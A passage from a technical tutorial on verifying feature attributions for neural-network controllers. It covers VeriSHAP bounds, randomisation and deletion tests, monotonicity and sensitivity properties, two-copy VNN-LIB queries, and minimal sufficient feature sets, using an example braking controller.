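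2. It finds a lower and an upper bound on Δ_i(S) that hold for every set in the branch.
3. It multiplies these bounds by the branch's weight and adds up the results for all branches:

Σ_B Λ_B Δ_low(B) ≤ φ_i ≤ Σ_B Λ_B Δ_high(B).

4. If the two totals are too far apart, it picks a branch and splits it on one of the open features. One new branch treats that feature as known and the other treats it as missing.

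The second step uses bound propagation. VeriSHAP lets each open feature take any value between its baseline and its current reading. It calculates the range of every node in the first layer, then uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's, and so on to the output. In a real set, each feature takes one of the two end values. The ranges therefore cover every real set, but they also cover values in between, which can make the bounds loose.

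Controller A shows how the bounds tighten. Suppose it has the unused second speed sensor w, and the baseline is the open road. To bound the gap's score, VeriSHAP starts with one branch containing all four sets of the other two features. For closing speeds from 0 to 0.7, adding the gap raises the command by between 0 and 0.6, so the score lies between 0 and 0.6. Splitting on the closing speed gives two branches, each with weight ½. The gap contributes exactly 0 if the closing speed is missing and 0.6 if it is known, regardless of w. Both bounds are now ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.30, so VeriSHAP has found the exact score from two branches instead of four sets.

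Branching can avoid many checks when a network behaves linearly over many sets at once. A completely linear network needs only the first branch. In the worst case, the splitting continues until every branch contains a single set, which is no better than checking every set.

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with a standard program that enumerates every set. They used small networks trained on public datasets, a background of 100 examples, and a time limit of 600 seconds. The table gives median times for some of the datasets. "Within 10%" means the exact value differs from the midpoint of the bounds by at most 10% of the network's output.

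| Features | Enumeration | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| 22 | Out of memory | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| 25 | Out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| 30 | Out of memory | 49 s | 322 s | Not reached |
| 60 | Out of memory | 13 s | Not reached | Not reached |

Enumeration is faster for up to 20 features, and VeriSHAP becomes useful beyond that. But the number of features does not fully determine the difficulty. VeriSHAP failed to find tight bounds for three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features.

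The networks in the table range from a single hidden layer of eight nodes to two layers of 32. In a separate test with 22 features, the researchers enlarged a single hidden layer to as many as 32,768 nodes, and running time grew in proportion to the number of parameters. They suggest that the complexity of the decision boundary affects running time more than the size of the network does. Nearly all these networks classified the data equally well and probably had similar boundaries, so a controller with a more intricate control law could take much longer. Running time also depends on the type of node. Computing exact values took 25 seconds for a network with eight ReLU nodes and 670 seconds for one with eight tanh nodes, which produce a smooth curve instead of straight pieces.

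Exact values also let researchers measure the errors of sampling-based estimators. On three datasets with 22, 23 and 25 features, the researchers ran KernelSHAP and a newer estimator, TreeMSR, with as many samples as the graphics card's memory allowed. Neither matched VeriSHAP's accuracy. A single run was much faster but gave no measure of its possible error. Running KernelSHAP 100 times to estimate that error took 346, 123 and 351 seconds, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25, 133 and 316 seconds. Another estimator, LeverageSHAP, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, and TreeMSR's accuracy varied across datasets.

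These bounds apply to SHAP values for a particular baseline or background. VeriSHAP could confirm the gap's score in controller A for any of the three baselines, but it cannot show which score best describes the controller.

### Randomising the weights

An attribution that describes what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the trained ones. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that randomizes the weights layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and recomputes the attribution each time. If the scores barely change, they can't depend much on the training.

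*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applied this test to image classifiers. One of the methods was a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards through the network to the input pixels. After one network was completely randomised, the method's attribution maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, ignoring signs. The paper also found that the paths the method followed through the network had changed about as much as they would for an unrelated random network, so the final maps hid a large change in the underlying calculation.

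The randomisation test needs some care with controllers, which often have few inputs. With two features, even unrelated scores fall in the same order about half the time, so the tester should repeat the randomisation many times and compare the scores' sizes as well as their order. With integrated gradients, a feature close to its baseline also tends to have a small score both before and after randomisation.

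Failing the test is good evidence against a method, but passing it proves little. The program that swaps the scores of the gap and the closing speed would pass, because its scores still change with the weights.

### Deleting and shuffling features

A deletion test replaces a feature's reading with a neutral value and measures how much the output changes. Replacing features with large attribution scores should cause large changes. Researchers in reinforcement learning often measure the agent's performance instead. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two versions of this test. Removing whatever the explanation marks as critical should lower performance substantially, while removing everything else should make little difference.

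The result of a deletion test depends on the replacement value. In controller A's usual state, replacing either the gap or the closing speed with its open-road value reduces the command from 0.6 to 0. Replacing the gap with 0.5 instead reduces the command by 0.4, and replacing the closing speed with 0.5 reduces it by 0.2. These unequal drops seem to contradict the equal Shapley values of 0.30, but both calculations are correct, and the Shapley values use the open-road baseline. The deletion test should therefore use the same baseline as the attribution.

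Deleting one feature at a time can also make redundant features look unimportant. Suppose a controller uses the higher of two speed readings and both sensors read 0.7. Deleting either reading changes nothing, so neither appears to matter, even though the controller needs at least one of them.

A more basic problem is that deletion, like marginal SHAP, can create inputs the controller never encounters. Permutation, which shuffles a feature's readings among recorded states, keeps each value realistic but can still produce impossible combinations. A large change in the output might then mean that the feature is important, or only that the network responds erratically to strange inputs. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) gives this as a reason the correct explanation is hard to establish for real data.

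*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful if they predict the effects of certain changes to the input and the model's training covered inputs changed in the same way. A controller trained only on complete sensor readings does not meet the second condition for deletion tests, which remove some of those readings. Some attribution methods also rely on unrealistic inputs, and developers can exploit this to build models whose attributions look harmless regardless of how the models behave in normal use.

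Engelhardt and colleagues ran a deletion test on all six controllers. They measured each feature's importance by averaging its absolute SHAP values over 1,000 states. They then fixed one feature at its average value, ran the controller for 100 episodes, and recorded the return. The table shows the correlation between a feature's importance and the return when that feature was fixed. A strongly negative correlation means that fixing the more important features lowered the return more.

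| Task | Inputs | Action dimensions | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.91 | 83% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | −0.69 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.56 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.04 | 0.1% |

The SHAP ranking was a good guide to which features mattered in the two simplest tasks, but a poor one in the harder tasks. In Hopper, hiding any single feature ruined performance, whatever its SHAP importance. Videos of other failures showed robots falling over after a feature with a low SHAP score was hidden. Hiding several features together often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one separately had done little harm.

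The researchers then trained new Hopper controllers, each without one of the features. Most achieved returns of around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the original controller with all its inputs. The original controller therefore needed features that the task did not strictly require. Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it produces a different network, so it can't show whether an attribution was faithful to the original one.

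The weak correlations do not show that the SHAP values were unfaithful either, because these values explained the controller's actions, while the test measured its return. A robot can need a sensor reading to stay upright even if that reading makes only small corrections to the action. Once the robot starts to fall, it also enters states that had little or no weight in the average importance. Measuring how much the action changes would test the SHAP values more directly. But the results do show that a low SHAP score is not a safe reason to remove a sensor or to assume the controller could cope with losing it.

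The attributions that look most sensible do not always score best on deletion tests. In *Playing the Network Backward*, a version of the paper's own method scored 0.711 on a measure of how much of the attribution fell on the object in the image, while the best established method scored 0.644. Other methods did better when the researchers deleted the highest-scoring pixels first. With a controller, too, the attribution closest to an engineer's expectations may not best predict how the network responds.

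### Networks with a known answer

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, and several comparisons that found many common metrics unreliable. They blame much of the problem on the lack of a correct answer to compare explanations with. One solution is to test attribution methods on networks whose workings are at least partly known.

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) tested attribution methods on networks trained on about 100,000 real beer reviews. Each network has two parts. The first selects some words from a review, and the second predicts a rating from those words alone. An unselected word might still affect the rating by affecting which other words are selected. For example, the first part might select "very" only when the next word is "good".

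To rule this out, the researchers kept only the reviews for which the network made the same selection again when given just the selected words. They also required at least one word whose removal changed the rating by 0.1 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. They then counted how often each attribution method ranked a word with no influence highest. SHAP did so in 2.7 to 4.7 per cent of reviews, depending on which aspect of the beer the network was rating. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, did so in 2.9 to 14.8 per cent, and L2X, which learns to pick out the most informative words, in 6.6 to 13 per cent.

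Some of these cases are not errors by SHAP's own definition. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a rule that returns 0.7 if a review contains "nice" and 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice". When both words appear, only "nice" determines the output, but the Shapley value of "good" is still 0.3 because "good" would have mattered if "nice" had been missing. The researchers describe their test as necessary but not sufficient, since they know only part of what the network does.

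More recently, *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) introduced small hand-built networks, each with one specific behaviour, such as a feature that cancels the effect of another. These work like unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on individual parts of a program. In one network, DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a baseline back through the network, gave large scores to inputs that could not affect the result. The cause was a normalisation step that Captum, a popular software library, applied in the wrong place. The error measure was 62.9 with the library's default settings and zero after the correction.

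KernelSHAP also appears to have had large sampling errors in these tests. On the networks with cancelling features, its average squared error was 0.470, compared with 0.055 for another Shapley estimator. On networks that computed a logical AND, the errors were 0.355 and 0.010. Lee and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP is inaccurate because it fits a linear model to a non-linear network. But when the fit uses every set of features and the correct weights, it gives the exact Shapley values even for a non-linear network. If both estimators used the same baseline, KernelSHAP's errors more likely came from using too few samples.

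Knowing exactly how a network works is not always enough to determine the correct scores. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues generate synthetic images, tables and time series from which they can remove a component without creating an unnatural input. Their reference score for a component is the drop in the network's output when they remove it. They tested nine widely used methods against such references and found significant limitations. For controller A with the open-road baseline, this definition gives both features a score of 0.6, roughly twice the score that Shapley values or integrated gradients give them. Comparing the sizes of scores therefore favours methods that define a score in a similar way to the reference.

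An unused input is a better reference because gradients, integrated gradients and marginal SHAP should all give it a score of zero. Conditional SHAP may not. An engineer can add an unused input to a real controller by attaching an extra input with zero weights, which doesn't change the controller's actions. If one of the first three methods gives this input a nonzero score, there is a programming mistake or a sampling error. This test doesn't check the scores of features that the controller does use. Hand-built networks can test those scores more fully, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a method's results on such networks may not carry over to real ones.

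## Which formal properties constrain an attribution

Engineers usually want to draw conclusions about the controller from an accurate attribution. A score of zero suggests that a feature does not matter, and a positive score for closing speed suggests that the car brakes harder when it closes faster. These conclusions cover many states, but the attribution explains the command in only one. A verifier can test such a conclusion if the engineer writes it as a property and specifies the region of states it covers.

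A natural starting region is the box spanned by the input and the baseline, which contains every state whose features all lie between their baseline and current values. For controller A at g = 0.1 and v = 0.7, with the open-road baseline, the box covers gaps from 0.1 to 1 and closing speeds from 0 to 0.7. Baseline Shapley values, which fill in missing features from a single baseline, use only the corners of this box. Integrated gradients uses only the diagonal from the baseline to the input. A property that holds throughout the box therefore holds at every state either method uses.

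A property with a smaller domain may not constrain the scores. Controller A's specification applies to gaps up to 0.2 and closing speeds of at least 0.5. Of the box's four corners, only the current state lies in that region, so the proof places no limit on the score of either feature.

### Independence, monotonicity and sensitivity

Let p and q be two states in the box that differ only in feature i, with q_i > p_i. Three properties restrict how the output f can change between them:

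- Independence: f(q) = f(p).
- Monotonicity: f(q) ≥ f(p).
- A sensitivity bound L: |f(q) − f(p)| ≤ L(q_i − p_i).

The Shapley value φ_i is a weighted average of contributions. Each contribution is the output at a corner where feature i has its reading x_i, minus the output at the corner that differs only in having feature i at its baseline value x′_i. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so any bound that holds for every contribution also holds for φ_i. Under independence, every contribution is zero, so φ_i = 0. Under monotonicity, no contribution is negative when x_i ≥ x′_i, so φ_i ≥ 0. Under a sensitivity bound, the absolute value of every contribution is at most L|x_i − x′_i|, so |φ_i| ≤ L|x_i − x′_i|.

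The integrated gradients score for feature i is x_i − x′_i times the average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. If f is independent of x_i, the derivative is zero, and so is the score. If f is nondecreasing in x_i, the derivative is never negative, so the score is either zero or has the same sign as x_i − x′_i. If a sensitivity bound keeps the derivative between −L and L, the score's magnitude is at most L|x_i − x′_i|.

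If the reading is below the baseline, monotonicity implies a score of zero or less. The signs reverse if the output never rises as the feature rises. Controller A's command never rises as the gap grows, and the gap's reading of 0.1 is above the all-zeros baseline, so its score cannot be positive. The same is true for any controller that brakes less at larger gaps, which explains why the odd-looking scores of −0.05 and −0.10 for that baseline are not positive.

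*Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, states the monotonicity result for baseline Shapley values as a theorem. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* uses a related axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, if the output never decreases as any feature moves from its baseline towards its reading, then no score is negative. The derivation above needs the condition only for the feature in question.

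All three properties are limits on a slope. If the output changes by between a and b per unit of feature i everywhere in the box, and x_i ≥ x′_i, then

a(x_i − x′_i) ≤ score ≤ b(x_i − x′_i).

Tight limits can prove a ranking. With the baseline in the middle of the scales, controller A's node is active throughout the box, so the slope is −1 for the gap and +1 for the closing speed. The gap's score must then be 0.4 and the closing speed's 0.2 under either method. With the open-road baseline, the slope ranges from −1 to 0 for the gap and from 0 to 1 for the closing speed. The gap's score can then be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 and the closing speed's anywhere from 0 to 0.7, so these limits don't prove which is larger.

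Two conditions apply in practice. The first concerns derivatives, which do not exist at the kinks of a ReLU network. This is harmless if the diagonal only crosses a kink, but can be a problem if it runs along one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), where integrated gradients is undefined. Software will still return numbers, based on its own convention for the slope at a kink, but the derivations do not cover them.

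Marginal SHAP averages baseline Shapley values over many background states, so the property has to hold on the box for each background state. Monotonicity fixes the sign of the score only if the reading is at least as high as every background value or at least as low as every one. A closing speed in the middle of the background values can have a score of either sign, even if the controller always brakes harder at higher speeds.

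### Output ranges

Suppose a verifier proves that the output stays between l and h throughout the box. Each Shapley contribution is a difference between two outputs in that range, so it cannot exceed h − l in size, and neither can the score:

|φ_i| ≤ h − l.

No such limit applies to a single integrated gradients score. By completeness, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the range limits their sum, but large positive and negative scores can cancel out. Consider a controller that compares two speed sensors:

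u = max(0, 100(v₁ − v₂) + 0.5) − max(0, 100(v₁ − v₂) − 0.5).

A proof that bounds differences in a controller's output is enough to bound its Shapley values, but bounding integrated gradients requires a proof about slopes. For example, suppose a controller reads two sensors and its command always lies between 0 and 1. Both sensors read 0.7, and the baseline is 0 for both. On the straight line from the baseline to this input, the two readings are always equal and the command stays at 0.5. The slopes along that line are +100 and −100, so integrated gradients gives the sensors scores of +70 and −70, while their Shapley values are +0.5 and −0.5.

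Most safety specifications set output ranges. According to *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023), verification tools usually aim to check that all outputs for a set of allowed inputs stay within safe bounds. Controller A's specification has this form, and the ten ACAS Xu properties restrict either the size or the order of the scores over a region. Property 1 only caps the score for "clear of conflict" at 1500, so an engineer would also need a lower bound on that score to derive a limit on an attribution.

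Even a two-sided range does not show which feature matters. The controller u = v ignores the gap and u = 1 − g ignores the closing speed, yet both satisfy controller A's specification, because v is at least 0.5 and 1 − g is at least 0.8 in the region the specification covers. An attribution that gives both features large scores may match what whoever wrote the specification intended, but the specification does not require those scores.

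### Why a score cannot prove a property

The derivations do not work in reverse. Suppose someone adds a lamp signal w to controller A by mistake:

u = max(0, v − g) + max(0, w − 0.5).

The lamp is unrelated to the traffic ahead. At w = 0.4 with a baseline of 0, the second term is zero throughout the box, so both methods correctly give the lamp a score of zero. But at w = 0.9 the lamp adds 0.4 to the command, which exceeds the braking threshold of 0.3, so the car would brake on an empty road.

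The zero score is consistent with independence for lamp signals from 0 to 0.4, but it provides no information about higher values. To claim that the lamp never affects braking, an engineer must verify independence over the lamp signal's full range.

Other tools can find the problem from the same state. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe using a verifier to find the smallest increase and the smallest decrease in one feature that would change a network's prediction. On an open road with w = 0.4, an increase of 0.4 in the lamp signal would trigger braking, while no decrease would. They suggest using these distances to gauge a feature's importance. The distances apply only when the other features are at or near their current values, so a large distance in one state does not establish independence either.

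Even inside the box, the output can depend on an input whose score is zero. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of the minimum of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1). The second input is the smaller one all along the straight line between these points, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole change of 1 and the first input zero. But reducing the first input to 0.5 would halve the output.

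Shapley values can miss a dependence because contributions of opposite sign cancel. Suppose a controller brakes when two speed sensors disagree, with braking command u = |v₁ − v₂|. If both sensors read 0.7 and the baseline is 0 for both, revealing either reading first raises the command by 0.7, and revealing the other then lowers it by 0.7. Each sensor's Shapley value is the average of its contributions over both orders, which is zero, even though the command depends only on these two sensors.

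Nor does a positive score prove monotonicity. Controller B brakes less as the closing speed rises above 0.8:

u = max(0, v − g − 2 max(0, v − 0.8)).

Inside the box, at g = 0.1, the command is 0.7 at a closing speed of v = 0.8 but 0.6 at v = 0.9, so the car brakes less when it is closing faster. The attributions at v = 0.9 don't reveal this fault. With the open-road baseline, both Shapley values are 0.30, the same as for controller A in its usual state, and integrated gradients gives the closing speed 0.20 and the gap 0.40. The Shapley values don't show the fault because their calculation never uses a closing speed of 0.8. Integrated gradients does pass through the faulty region, but larger positive slopes elsewhere on the diagonal outweigh the negative ones.

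### Using a score to refute a property

An exact score can still disprove a property. If monotonicity in feature i holds and the feature's reading is at or above the baseline, its score cannot be negative, so a negative score proves a violation. A Shapley value is an average of contributions, so if it is negative, at least one contribution is too. That contribution is the difference in output between two inputs that differ only in feature i, and the input with the higher value of i has the lower output. These two inputs are a counterexample to monotonicity, and an exact calculation has already evaluated both.

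Changing the baseline exposes the fault in controller B. Take g = 0.5 and v = 0.8 as the baseline, and g = 0.1 and v = 1 as the current state. The four corners are:

- Nothing known: g = 0.5, v = 0.8, command 0.3.
- Only the gap known: g = 0.1, v = 0.8, command 0.7.
- Only the closing speed known: g = 0.5, v = 1, command 0.1.
- Both known: g = 0.1, v = 1, command 0.5.

The closing speed's score is

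φ_v = ½ [(0.1 − 0.3) + (0.5 − 0.7)] = −0.20.

The closing-speed reading is above the baseline, so the score disproves the claim that the car always brakes at least as hard at higher closing speeds. With the gap at 0.1, raising the closing speed from 0.8 to 1 reduces the braking command from 0.7 to 0.5. Running the network on both inputs confirms this.

Similar reasoning applies to the other properties:

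| Property claimed on the box | Shapley value that refutes it | Integrated gradients score that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Output does not depend on feature i | Any nonzero score | Any nonzero score |
| Output never falls as feature i rises, and the reading is at or above the baseline | Any negative score | Any negative score |
| Sensitivity to feature i is at most L | Size greater than L times the change in the feature | Size greater than L times the change in the feature |
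| Output stays between l and h | Size greater than h − l | No single score; a sum of scores greater than h − l in size |

The entries assume exact scores, but some estimates also suffice. A common way to estimate Shapley values is to average contributions over randomly chosen orderings. If this average is negative, at least one sampled contribution was negative, and the two states used to compute it are a real counterexample. Similarly, if the sum that approximates integrated gradients is negative, the slope must be negative at one or more of the sampled points. KernelSHAP and FastSVERL do not average observed contributions, so sampling noise or training error can produce a negative score without any violation.

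VeriSHAP, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, can determine the sign of a SHAP value before it finds the exact value. If the upper bound on the value is below zero, monotonicity fails, even if the lower bound is much lower. This matters because computing exact SHAP values for neural networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem.

Conditional SHAP scores cannot refute these properties. The unused speed sensor in the earlier example got a nonzero conditional score, and the sign of a score can also mislead. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function 100x + y, with three equally likely states in which (x, y) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The function always rises with y, but when x = 1, the conditional score of y falls from 16.1 at y = 0 to −7.9 at y = 1. The score falls because learning that y = 1 makes x = 1 less likely, and x affects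 the output far more than y does.

If a verifier has already proved monotonicity, a negative baseline Shapley value indicates a mistake in the calculation. For example, Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum of 5 and 1, but the formula gives 0.5 for each input. The minimum never falls as either input rises, so −1.5 is impossible. The printed values add up to 1, as they should, so checking the sum would not have revealed the mistake.

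### Queries with two copies of the network

An output range applies to each evaluation of the network separately. Independence, monotonicity and sensitivity compare two evaluations, so a counterexample is a pair of evaluations rather than a single state. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) explains the standard solution, called self-composition, in which the verifier runs the network alongside a copy of itself and checks a property that relates the two results.

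The current version of the VNN-LIB language supports this directly. The following query checks whether a controller can brake less when the closing speed is higher. The inputs, numbered from zero, are the gap, closing speed and lamp signal. A complete file starts with a line stating the language version.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,3])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network f2
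  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input P real [1,3])
  (declare-output Q real [1,1]))

; every feature lies between 0 and 1
(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= P[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,2] 0.0) (<= X[0,2] 1.0)))
; the gap and lamp signal are the same in both states
(assert (== X[0,0] P[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,2] P[0,2]))
; the second state has the higher closing speed ...
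(assert (>= P[0,1] X[0,1]))
; ... but the weaker braking command
(assert (< Q[0,0] Y[0,0]))
```

The query describes a violation, so UNSAT means the controller is monotone in closing speed. For controller B, with an unused third input for the lamp, the verifier should return SAT with a pair such as (g, v) = (0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, 1).

To check that the lamp has no effect, the engineer sets the gap and closing speed equal in both states and lets the two lamp signals vary between 0 and 1. The last assertion becomes `(!= Q[0,0] Y[0,0])`. For the controller with the lamp fault, signals of 0.4 and 0.9 satisfy the query, because the commands differ by 0.4. For a sensitivity bound, the last assertion requires the output difference to exceed L times the feature difference.

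The equalities for the other features are easy to forget. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to express several two-copy properties for existing verifiers, but its definition of monotonicity orders one input and leaves the others free. Controller A would violate that definition, read literally, because the closing speed can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 while the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.9, and the command then falls from 0.4 to zero, as it should.

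The `equal-to` line specifies that both declarations refer to the same network file. Version 1.0 of the language allowed only one network per query, so engineers had to merge the two copies into a single model. Roy, Daggitt and colleagues, who set out version 2.0, object that merging prevents a verifier from using what it derives about one copy to analyse the other, and that the merged model is not the one in the vehicle. The type `real` lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed controller uses floating-point numbers, so tiny violations may still occur after a proof.

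### What the queries cost

In the worst case, a two-copy query is in the same complexity class as an ordinary query. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that checking independence in a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is efficient in every case. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already established the same result for monotonicity. Wurm also showed that monotonicity is probably harder to check in networks with sigmoid nodes, and suggested that this is why existing tools either accept only piecewise linear networks or do not guarantee an answer.

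Problems in the same complexity class can take different amounts of time to solve. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLU nodes instead of 300, which squares the number of possible activation patterns. Analysing the copies separately can fail even on very simple problems. For controller A, each copy's command can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so these ranges alone cannot rule out that the command falls as the closing speed rises.

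Tracking the difference between the copies proves both monotonicity and a sensitivity bound of 1 without splitting any node into cases. When the gaps are equal, the values controller A's node receives differ by the difference in closing speed, Δv ≥ 0. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values or increases the distance between them, so the difference between the commands is between 0 and Δv.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. Their tool, SABRE, tracks the difference between each node and its twin in the other copy. When the resulting bounds are too loose, it considers positive and negative differences separately. In a small example, splitting on a difference between twins narrowed the range of the output difference to between −0.067 and 0.15, compared with −0.15 to 0.15 when splitting a single node.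 On 817 problems, including some from ACAS Xu, SABRE solved more and ran faster than methods that split single nodes.

These problems concerned global robustness, which requires that similar inputs always produce similar outputs. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where a small change in the surroundings should not drastically change the action. SABRE relies on outer estimates, so it may fail to prove a true property. It checks each apparent counterexample by running the network on both states.

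A global robustness proof also limits attributions, though usually less tightly than a proof about one feature. If the output changes by at most δ whenever no feature changes by more than ε, then moving feature i from its baseline to its reading in steps of at most ε changes the output by at most δ per step. Its Shapley value is therefore at most δ times the number of steps.

Another method uses one copy of the network and checks its slope. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) searches for the lowest value of ∂f/∂x_i over the input domain, using a binary variable for each ReLU node. If that value is zero or more, the network is monotone in that feature. The solver can stop before finding the exact minimum if it proves a lower bound of zero. The paper describes exact solutions as impractical for about a thousand binary variables. This check is especially useful for integrated gradients,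 because lower and upper bounds on the slope directly give bounds on the score.

Once an engineer has proved that a network is monotone in every feature, computing its output range over a box takes only two evaluations, because the lowest and highest outputs must lie at two opposite corners. This is why controller A's lowest command in its specified region was at g = 0.2 and v = 0.5. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses a more general form of this structure by training networks to have it from the start.

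Independence is the property a trained network is most likely to fail. Wurm points out that a network will usually depend at least slightly on any feature that correlates with anything in its training data, though often too little to matter. A more realistic query searches for two lamp signals whose commands differ by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.01. If the verifier finds no such pair, the lamp's Shapley value must lie between −0.01 and 0.01 for any state and baseline in the region. Integrated gradients can still be large when the output barely changes, so users of that method should verify a sensitivity bound instead.

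Monotonicity can also fail in only part of the input space. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) studies a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. Its method iteratively refines lower and upper bounds on the volume of input space where monotonicity fails. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (2024), by Ducoffe and several of the same researchers, presents the analysis as support for certifying avionics software.

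For a network like this, the sign of a score is still guaranteed if the box between the input and the baseline avoids the faulty region. An engineer can check this by restricting the two-copy query to that box. The query is often easier on this smaller region, but the result covers only that explanation, so a different state or baseline may need a new proof.

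## Using a verifier to test a set of important features

A verifier can test whether the readings with the highest attribution scores decided the controller's action. If they did, the action should stay the same whatever the other readings are. Without this test, many people see that the gap and the closing speed have the highest scores and conclude that the car braked because of those two readings, which is a stronger claim than the scores support.

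### Sufficient, minimal and minimum sets

Let x be the current state, c the controller's decision in that state, and D the set of states under consideration. A set of features S is sufficient if

for every state z in D: z_i = x_i for all i in S implies that the decision at z is c.

A set of features S is sufficient if holding those features at their current values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take within the domain D. To test whether S is sufficient, the verifier fixes the features in S, lets the others vary over D, and searches for a state with a different decision. It returns UNSAT if S is sufficient, and SAT with a counterexample if it is not. For a controller with a continuous output, the engineer first has to define what counts as the same decision, such as an output u ≥ 0.3 or a command within some tolerance of the current one.

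The set of all features is always sufficient, but an engineer learns nothing from it. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1. When all three are 1, fixing the first two guarantees the decision and fixing either one alone does not, so they form a minimal sufficient set. But fixing only the third input also guarantees the decision, so the minimum sufficient set has one feature. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, so all three inputs in this example are relevant.

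A greedy algorithm finds a minimal set with one query per feature:

1. Fix every feature at its current value.
2. Choose a feature and ask the verifier whether the decision can change when this feature and all those already freed vary over D.
3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, leave the feature free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn. The features that are still fixed form a minimal sufficient set.

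One pass is enough because freeing more features can only add states for the verifier to search. If freeing a feature early in the pass would allow the decision to change, freeing it at the end would too.

At g = 0.1 and v = 0.7, controller A gives a command of 0.6 and the car brakes. In this example, D contains every gap and closing speed from 0 to 1. With the closing speed fixed and the gap free, the verifier finds a counterexample such as g = 0.5, where the command is only 0.2, so the gap must stay fixed. With the gap fixed and the closing speed free, v = 0.3 also gives a command of 0.2, so both features are needed.

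The result is different if D is the region covered by controller A's specification. The car brakes everywhere in this region, so the empty set is sufficient. The same is true whenever a verifier has proved that a controller takes one action throughout a region, because differences in the readings there never change the action. To find out which readings matter for braking, the engineer has to choose a D that includes states in which the car does not brake.

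Engineers can also limit how far each free feature may move from its current value. For controller A in the same state, the minimal sets depend on this limit:

| Largest change allowed in each free feature | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.15 | The empty set |
| More than 0.15, up to 0.3 | {gap} and {closing speed} |
| More than 0.3 | {gap, closing speed} |

With a limit of 0.2, the greedy algorithm returns only one of the two minimal sets, depending on the order in which it frees the features. If it frees the gap first, the command can fall to 0.4 and the car still brakes, so the gap stays free. Freeing the closing speed as well would allow a command of 0.2, so the result is {closing speed}. In the opposite order, the result is {gap}. A feature missing from one minimal set may still be relevant. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so an engineer could test all 32 sets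 of features and find every minimal one, if the verifier can resolve all the queries.

### Finding a minimum set

For controllers with more inputs, testing every set takes too long. A common alternative is to look for contrastive sets, whose features can change the decision when they vary and all the others stay fixed. Every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every contrastive set. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive set would be free to vary and could change the decision.

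Suppose a controller uses the higher of two speed readings:

u = max(0, max(v₁, v₂) − g).

The gap is 0.1 and both speed sensors read 0.7. Increasing the gap can stop the car from braking, so {g} is contrastive. Lowering one speed reading has no effect because the controller uses the other, but lowering both can stop the braking, so {v₁, v₂} is also contrastive. The minimum sufficient sets are the smallest sets that contain a feature from each of these, which are {g, v₁} and {g, v₂}. In a similar controller, deleting one feature at a time made both speed sensors look unimportant. The sufficient sets show that at least one speed reading is necessary and that either is enough when combined with the gap.

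Finding the smallest set that includes a feature from every contrastive set is NP-hard. Bassan and colleagues note that existing optimisation software can often solve it in practice, and that small contrastive sets tend to be easy to find because neural networks are sensitive to small changes in their inputs.

### Testing the top-ranked features of an attribution

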